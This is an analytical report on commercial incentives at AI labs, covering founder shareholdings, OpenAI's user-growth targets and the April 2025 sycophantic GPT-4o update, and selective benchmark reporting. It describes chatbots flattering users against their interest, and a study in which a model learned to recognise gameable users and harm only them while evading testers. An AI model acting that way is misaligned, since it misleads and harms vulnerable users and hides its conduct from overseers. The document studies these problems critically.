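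The conditions probably matter less than the shares the founders already own. Each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* A 1% rise in the share price adds at least $200 million to such a stake, about eleven times Amodei's pay for 2025. A bonus for good safety work would have to be very large to create a comparable incentive.

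Chief executives of the larger companies are in a similar position. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported pay of $10.9 million for Sundar Pichai in 2025, of which $8.8 million was for security. His pay was $213.9 million by a second measure, which includes changes in the value of shares he has yet to receive (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, 2026). Meta spent about $25.1 million on security and private flights for Mark Zuckerberg (Lin, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, 2026). That spending doesn't show what Meta wants from him, and his wealth comes from his Meta shares. Microsoft is unusual in linking part of its executives' pay to cybersecurity.

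Large shareholdings give executives a financial reason to care about safety. A disaster that customers could trace to one company's model would probably wreck its share price, and an executive with $20 billion in shares has more to lose than one on a salary. But the share price responds most reliably to visible harm that the company has to pay for. It gives executives much less reason to worry about a small chance of a very large harm that would fall mostly on people who own no shares.

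### Musk's SpaceX awards

SpaceX, which owns xAI, paid Elon Musk a salary of $54,080 in 2025. In January and March 2026 it granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares, worth about $175 billion at its planned listing price and potentially $1.1 trillion. *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX* (Gerut, 2026) describes the terms from the company's prospectus.

Musk will earn all the shares only if he stays at SpaceX and its market value reaches $7.5 trillion, about four times the value it expected at its listing. SpaceX must also put a million people on Mars and build data centres off Earth with 100 terawatts of computing, nearly 59,000 times its total computing capacity at the end of September 2026. None of the conditions that Gerut and Reuters report concerns rocket or AI safety.

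SpaceX calls the Mars and data-centre goals, which have no deadline, "improbable". Eric Hoffmann of Farient Advisors, a pay consultancy, puts Musk's chance of reaching them at 0.00%. A reward that nobody expects him to earn is a poor incentive, and his roughly 4.3 billion other Class B shares already give him ample reason to want a higher share price.

The awards have a more immediate effect on control. Each Class B share carries ten votes, and each Class A share, the kind the public can buy, carries one. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. He can vote the restricted shares now, even if he never earns them. Gerut concludes that the package is mainly meant to keep him in charge. Outsiders can learn something about Musk's ambitions from it, but little about what he will ask xAI's engineers to do in the near term.

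### Commercial pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic also gives its founders control and argues that this protects safety. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company tells investors that in its culture "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". If that is true, k would be negative in the multitask model, and stronger rewards for product work would also produce more safety work. Recruitment is one way this might happen. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told NPR that many employees joined because of the company's focus on safety.

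Anthropic acknowledges that the two goals can conflict. It warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price, and it lists some commercial sacrifices it has already made. In April 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It has also chosen not to develop image and video generators, to keep its computing power for research and safety. The second example is weaker evidence, because a company short of computing power that sells mostly to businesses might have skipped image generation anyway.

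Five classes of shares are meant to keep outside investors from overruling such decisions:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share on ordinary matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
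| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

The trust's members, who have no financial interest in the company, choose four of its seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three, and four founders are enough to decide the Class F share's vote. Even an investor who bought every Class A share on the market to push for a faster launch could not replace the board.

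Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that the trust would survive a serious dispute. All seven founders, acting together, can dissolve it with the support of a majority of the voting shareholders. He imagines a dispute over delaying an advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests, with founders and employees siding against the trustees. Thezvi reads the prospectus the same way, and adds that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

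Requiring all seven to agree does protect the trust, since one founder who sided with the trustees could save it. But the founders and staff all have a lot of money at stake. If the shares fell 5% because Anthropic postponed a launch, each founder would lose at least $1 billion on paper. Anthropic's employees hold about $232 billion in equity, an average of nearly $44 million each, though the typical employee probably has much less. Kreps expects that this much money will change the company's culture.

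The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken the personal motive. But the pledges aren't binding, and even a founder who keeps one has a reason to want a high share price, because it means more money for the causes they support. Anthropic's public benefit subsidiary has the same incentive. It will hold just under 5% of the company, and the board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by 50%, according to Mint.

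On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that the sale would strengthen Anthropic's resolve because it improved the company's finances. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion privately, and a company with that much cash can afford to postpone a product. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it will owe much of that whether or not its next model is ready.

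Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school gives the trust and the founders some credit for delaying Mythos. He told NPR that they agreed with each other, but that they also felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models fell behind over the summer and its growth slowed. If the founders hold back a model in a quarter like that, they will now learn within hours how much investors think the delay will cost.

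## User growth targets and sycophantic chatbots

OpenAI's executives have a daily count of ChatGPT's users. Internal dashboards tracked how much a new model added to that count, and staff heard the figures at company-wide meetings, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story. Low (2025) republished the story on his blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

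OpenAI began tracking usage as a metric only after ChatGPT's success. In early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement firm to count the chatbot's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that researchers asked why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". He was speaking to the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. That month OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

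AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such a model may exploit quirks of the people who rate its answers, so that the answers look better without improving.

### How a growth target reaches the model

A chatbot can come to flatter its users without anyone at the lab asking for flattery. Suppose an executive asks a product team to raise the number of daily users. The team can use what it knows about those users in two ways.

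An AI lab can train its model on users' reactions. Late in training, developers have the model write answers to prompts and score them with a reward signal, which makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. Users supply the data for the last signal by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side.

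The team can also use users' reactions to choose between finished versions of a model. In an A/B test, some users get one version and some get another, and the team compares ratings and return visits. A flattering version can do better on these measures even if it wasn't trained on user feedback.

In an invented example, someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Expert graders give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user feedback has weight w in the reward signal and the experts' grades have the rest, then

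honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

| w (weight on user feedback) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w passes about 0.43. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and engineers separately test two changes that each raise it by 0.15. Each change passes its test, because w reaches only 0.35 and the honest answer still scores higher. Together they raise w to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery.

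A company can interrupt this process by capping the weight of user feedback, or by testing each candidate model for sycophancy before anyone outside the company sees it. It can also let experienced testers block a release that seems wrong to them. If these checks fail, it can monitor the model after launch and restore the old version, but the public will already have used the new one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

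OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

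OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May was more specific. Engineers had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment. It has not published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

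OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily to please users before it added the thumbs data in April 2025. Even before the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI had trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some of them warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe, according to the Journal story that Low republished.

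Feedback also affected which version OpenAI chose. Engineers built many candidates and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that the test users liked HH and lists "usage patterns" among the things it compares in such tests, but it does not mention the return visits.

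Before a release, OpenAI's specialists also talk to the model, which they call a vibe check. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and according to three employees, it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The difference matters for judging the people who approved the release, because ignoring a vague unease is much easier to excuse than ignoring a specific warning.

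The testers had no number to set against the A/B results. The Model Spec told ChatGPT not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic had built one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used tests of faults such as deception mainly to track progress. In Schein's terms, avoiding sycophancy was an espoused value, but it was neither measured in the release process nor required for launch. The managers therefore had to weigh good scores against a few people's impressions. OpenAI decided to launch, and later called that "the wrong call".

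Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to curb the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. But that version, an update from late March known as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. An older version would have been less sycophantic, but OpenAI would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

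OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider trials with volunteers before launch, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative, such as testers' unease, and the A/B results looked good. This last promise constrains OpenAI only when testers object to a popular version, and outsiders would not normally hear of such a case.

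### What users prefer and what models learn

One bad update could be an accident, but researchers have also studied whether people generally reward sycophancy and whether models generally learn it.

Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, the best-known early work on the subject. They also examined the human judgements that developers use for training, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and automated judges trained on human choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

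*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how sycophantic chatbot answers affect people.

 

In a live-chat study, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 0.38 points higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 0.51 points higher (95% interval roughly 0.26 to 0.76). They were also 1.06 points more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. These estimates adjust for differences in participants' personality, background and attitudes to AI.

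A product team that ran this experiment as an A/B test would look at the ratings and return visits, choose the sycophantic chatbot, and not see the damage to the user's relationship. The study measured only whether people said they would come back, not whether they did. But OpenAI's test of HH, as the four employees described it, suggests the same pattern in people's actual visits.

Training on feedback may also produce a model that treats some people worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a chat resembling therapy, they made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning these users would reward answers they shouldn't. The model learned to recognise these users from their earlier messages and behaved harmfully only with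 them.

If a commercial chatbot targeted vulnerable users in this way, its average rating would still look good. Expert testers might notice nothing, because the model would treat them as ordinary users, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on vibe checks. The experiment shows only that such targeting can arise, since the users were artificial and the researchers decided in advance how many would be vulnerable.

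OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so heavy use could be a symptom rather than a cause. Either way, a company that treats heavy use as a sign of success would be counting some of the users who are doing worst as successes.

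Flattery can also drive users away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own comments, found that some people who noticed the flattery stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Many thought the company had made it sycophantic on purpose to keep them engaged. However, people who post about sycophancy are more alert to it than most. A brief A/B test would miss anyone who tired of the flattery a month later, which may be why OpenAI said after the April episode that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

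### The "code orange" of October 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red codes to tell staff how urgent a problem is, according to Quartz. It declared a code orange over sycophancy in the spring, and in October Turley declared another over growth. He wrote to all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. A linked memo set goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

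The memo's target of 5% growth by the end of December works out at about 2% a month, which is modest for ChatGPT. Its weekly users had grown by 8% or 9% a month, from 500 million in late April to more than 800 million by the autumn. Growth had probably slowed sharply, unless the 5% was on top of the growth the company already expected.

The timing of the growth goal is more revealing than its size. In the same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again, with a choice of personalities and erotic conversations for adults. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* discusses these changes alongside the growth goal. No one has published evidence that the goal caused them, and complaints that GPT-5 was cold would have been a reason to make them anyway.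 But managers had concluded that the safer personality was part of the growth problem, so the team had a reason to make ChatGPT warmer and a growth target for judging the result.

### The "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model. He asked for a faster and more reliable ChatGPT that could answer a wider range of questions and adapt better to each user. The people working on these improvements would have a daily call, and he encouraged temporary transfers between teams. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources, one of whom said the memo called for a "surge".

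To free people for this, Altman delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, Newsday reported, citing the Journal. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks, according to Schechner and colleagues. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) point out in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that OpenAI had been counting on several of the delayed products for revenue. The memo is better evidence of priorities than a list of aims would be, because Altman put ChatGPT's quality and popularity ahead of money the company could have started earning sooner, at least for those weeks.

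Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview that the company had declared code reds before when it wanted people to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one thing (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, described a code red as a way to define what "can be deprioritized". None of these reports lists safety testing among the delayed work, although executives overruled some employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2, the model released later that month.

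In the most contested part of the memo, which concerned training, Altman wrote that the main way to improve the model was "better use of user signals". For example, he wrote, OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two models' answers and vote. Such data had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also made the model more popular. According to the Journal story in Low, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. A person who worked on the model called the gain in daily users "a 'wow' bump".

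Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if it makes models more sycophantic, which goes further than the memo does. OpenAI says it had already adjusted its training so that user feedback could not have too much influence, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. In the invented example above, a company can safely raise w from 0.2 to 0.35. The danger is in not knowing where the tipping point is, and OpenAI didn't know in April. By December it had sycophancy tests that it had lacked in the spring, but it was also under more pressure to find out how close to that point it could get.

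### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also acknowledged tracking whether people return each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

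The denial and the October target are compatible. A daily active user counts once whether she stays for two minutes or ten hours, so a target for daily users gives the team no direct reason to lengthen a session, which makes daily users a better metric than minutes of use.

Return visits are weak evidence that a chatbot is useful. Someone who comes back each morning for help with spreadsheets adds as much to the count as someone who comes back to hear that his family is wrong about him. In the live-chat experiment, participants wanted to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to settle their quarrels, which is a reason to think the second case isn't rare. OpenAI would need a separate measure of how users are doing to tell the two cases apart.

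### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company searched a sample of conversations for signs of trouble and estimated the share of weekly users who showed them. It also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of trouble. The headcounts below apply OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users.

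| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Acceptable answers in hard tests, August GPT-5 | Same tests, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The percentages are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI warns. If its system wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 users for psychosis or mania, only about 2 of the 7 in 10,000 it reported would be real cases. The system must also miss some people who are ill, so the true figure could be higher. Psychiatric experts who spoke to the Times thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may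 be prone to delusional thinking.

The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. With 800 million users, it would talk to many people in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone. The same percentages for the months before and after the spring updates would help show what effect the sycophantic versions had, but OpenAI hasn't published them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Families have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says it isn't yet clear how much of a causal role AI plays.

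The test scores look dramatic partly because OpenAI picked conversations on which its models were likely to fail, and it used its own definition of a good answer. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In a separate comparison, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o, but found that GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

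OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. This is the most useful part of the announcement for studying its priorities, because it gives staff scores to consider alongside the return rate. How much those scores affect decisions depends on whether a bad one can stop a release, and OpenAI did not say what score a model needs to pass.

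### Growth and advertising in 2026

ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The last official figure, in January 2026, was still 800 million. Altman soon told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT met the October goal for daily users.

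In February OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite protests from people who had grown attached to it. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day (Fortune, 2026), which is about 100,000 people if ChatGPT has 100 million daily users. The Times had put the number of daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger. OpenAI risked losing some of its most loyal users, though a loss of 0.1% would barely change its usage metrics.

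Advertising could change the incentives more. Altman once called the combination of advertisements and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling". OpenAI had put its advertising work on hold under the code red, but in January 2026 it announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements in the United States in the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised that the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

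Most people use ChatGPT for free. Without advertising, a free user who chats for an extra hour uses computing power that OpenAI pays for, and brings in no money unless she later subscribes. With advertising, the extra hour gives OpenAI more chances to show her ads. OpenAI can keep both promises and still earn more when people talk to ChatGPT for longer, so its statement about time spent will be harder to honour than when long conversations only cost it money.

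## Benchmark scores in launch announcements

A company learns how popular a model is only after people have used it, so on launch day it promotes the model mainly with benchmark scores, usually in a table that compares it with its predecessor and a few competitors.

### Why companies want to rank first

Topping a leaderboard can help a company win customers and hire engineers and researchers, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. A rank is also a convenient target because it is easy to understand and check. In the code red memo, Altman asked for the top place on LM Arena rather than a particular score.

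But a rank doesn't show the size of the lead, so a lead of a fifth of a point can matter as much as a lead of ten points. A company can also lose first place without its model getting worse. In November 2024, Google's Gemini took the top spot on LM Arena on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st with another version. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) doubt that a company could retake first place that quickly unless it was testing several versions at once.

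For a while after a launch, the company's own figures are often the only ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) write in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to establish what a model can do. Independent checks arrive weeks or months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026).

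### How a table of accurate numbers can mislead

Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results, settings or comparisons and leaving out the others. It doesn't require a single false number.

Developers choose which benchmarks to report. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 without scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a mathematics test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that developers may leave out MMLU because several leading models score above 90% on it, so it no longer separates them. The paper adds that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, and a reader can't tell which reason applies. A partial remedy is to look for tests that several developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*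 (2026) took the headline tables of five recent releases, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, and kept only the benchmarks that at least two of them cited.

A developer may have paid for the benchmark it reports. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from experts. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that the two kept their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and that they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Readers of the o3 announcement had no chance to take the funding into account, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

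The choice of competitors also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September 2026, has 34 rows of ability scores, 26 of which include at least one competitor's model. An Anthropic model beats Astra in five of these, so OpenAI did disclose some defeats. But the only competitors in the table are three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table omits Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which was ahead of Astra on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

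OpenAI left the cells for Anthropic's Claude Fable models blank on three biology and chemistry tests because the models' safeguards make them refuse most of the questions. On two other tests, the scores listed under Fable come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, also comes from a version without the usual safeguards. The version on sale refuses that kind of work, so the score can help a security official assess the danger but is of little use to a customer evaluating the product.

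The number of attempts allowed can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI published all four numbers. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would have widened the gap from 32 points to 43.

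Critics accused xAI of publishing misleading benchmark charts when it launched Grok 3 in 2025, as Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* mentions. OpenAI employees complained that xAI's chart included Grok 3's score from answering each mathematics problem 64 times and taking the most common answer, but omitted the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

Leaving out problems that a model failed also raises its score. A model that solves 410 of 500 problems would go from 82% to 86% if its developer dropped 25 of the 90 it failed. There can be good reasons to drop some problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. It compared Astra with Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks, so the comparison is fair, but neither score can be compared with results on the full set. Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading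 for this benchmark in its Fable 5.1 documentation. Two announcements can therefore give different scores for the same model on what looks like the same test.

Scores can also change after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that five metrics had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false claims, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and has since returned to 87.8% on OpenAI's page. The highest and lowest of these scores match 36 and 32 correct answers out of 41, so a drop of almost 10 percentage points reflects a difference of four problems.

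OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions to get a better score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model and its settings are still changing. Some of OpenAI's edits raised Anthropic's scores, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But someone at OpenAI also thought it worth changing Astra's score on a coding test from 57.7% to 57.9%, a difference well within the variation the company had described.

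### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. Astra's launch included an unusually well-documented example of how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

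| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets the model write notes to itself and carry them forward, but not much else. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These features keep the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. Astra did better with them at the lowest effort setting than without them at the highest.

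OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 come from the Standard harness, but according to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". On the Standard harness, Astra's lead over Opus 5 shrinks from 70 points to 32.5, which is still a large advance. However, The Next Web reported that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so even the smaller gap may partly reflect how well each model performs without help. The outlet admitted that its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

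The higher score can reasonably be defended, because any developer who pays for Astra can use the features in question, and they made the test cheaper to run. ARC Prize now publishes both results and treats them as measuring different things, one how models compare under equal conditions and the other how well a model does with its maker's tools. The problem is putting the two kinds of result in the same row.

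The table may also explain another change that Forlini noticed. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch put Astra's score at 98.6%, the result at maximum effort. The published announcement used the result at high effort, which was better. OpenAI does disclose that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

*GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes found lower scores than developers claimed. But a lower score doesn't by itself show that the developer's figure was wrong. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on programming problems when it tested the model with OpenAI's own agent software.

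### Publishing the best of several scores

Publishing only the best of several results inflates a score, even if each result was measured fairly. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants of a model, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. Some variants will score too high by luck, so if the company publishes only the highest score, it will exceed the true one by c × σ on average. If the errors are normally distributed, c depends only on N, and is about 1.5 for ten variants and about 2.0 for 27.

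An experiment on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, gives an idea of σ. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, to turn visitors' votes between anonymous models into scores that account for each opponent's strength. In March 2025 researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, secretly entered two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models landed between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 11 points.

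With 27 equally good variants, the published score would be about 22 points too high. A model with a real 22-point lead wins about 53% of direct comparisons, so users would hardly notice the difference, but 22 points could move a model up several places in the ranking.

The answer changes when some variants really are better than others. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best observed score will on average exceed the average variant's true score by

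c × √(σ² + τ²)

Luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that, and the rest is real improvement. The table uses σ = 11 and an invented τ of 15 points.

| Variants tested | c | Inflation, equally good variants | Inflation, τ = 15 | Real gain over the average variant, τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 19 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 24 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 15 | 27 |

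So testing different variants produces a higher published score but less inflation, because the winner is more likely to be the best variant. The experimenters also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. That gap is about twice what measurement error typically produces, so at least part of it is probably real.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

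These experiments were part of the study by Singh and colleagues at Cohere and several universities. They began it after noticing that the leaderboard seemed to show one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than competitors' models. Cohere therefore had a stake in the findings, which they acknowledge in the paper.

The researchers assembled records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The leaderboard's public data leave out private tests, so the team also collected 5,800 comparisons from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer incorrectly, so the counts of private tests are approximate.

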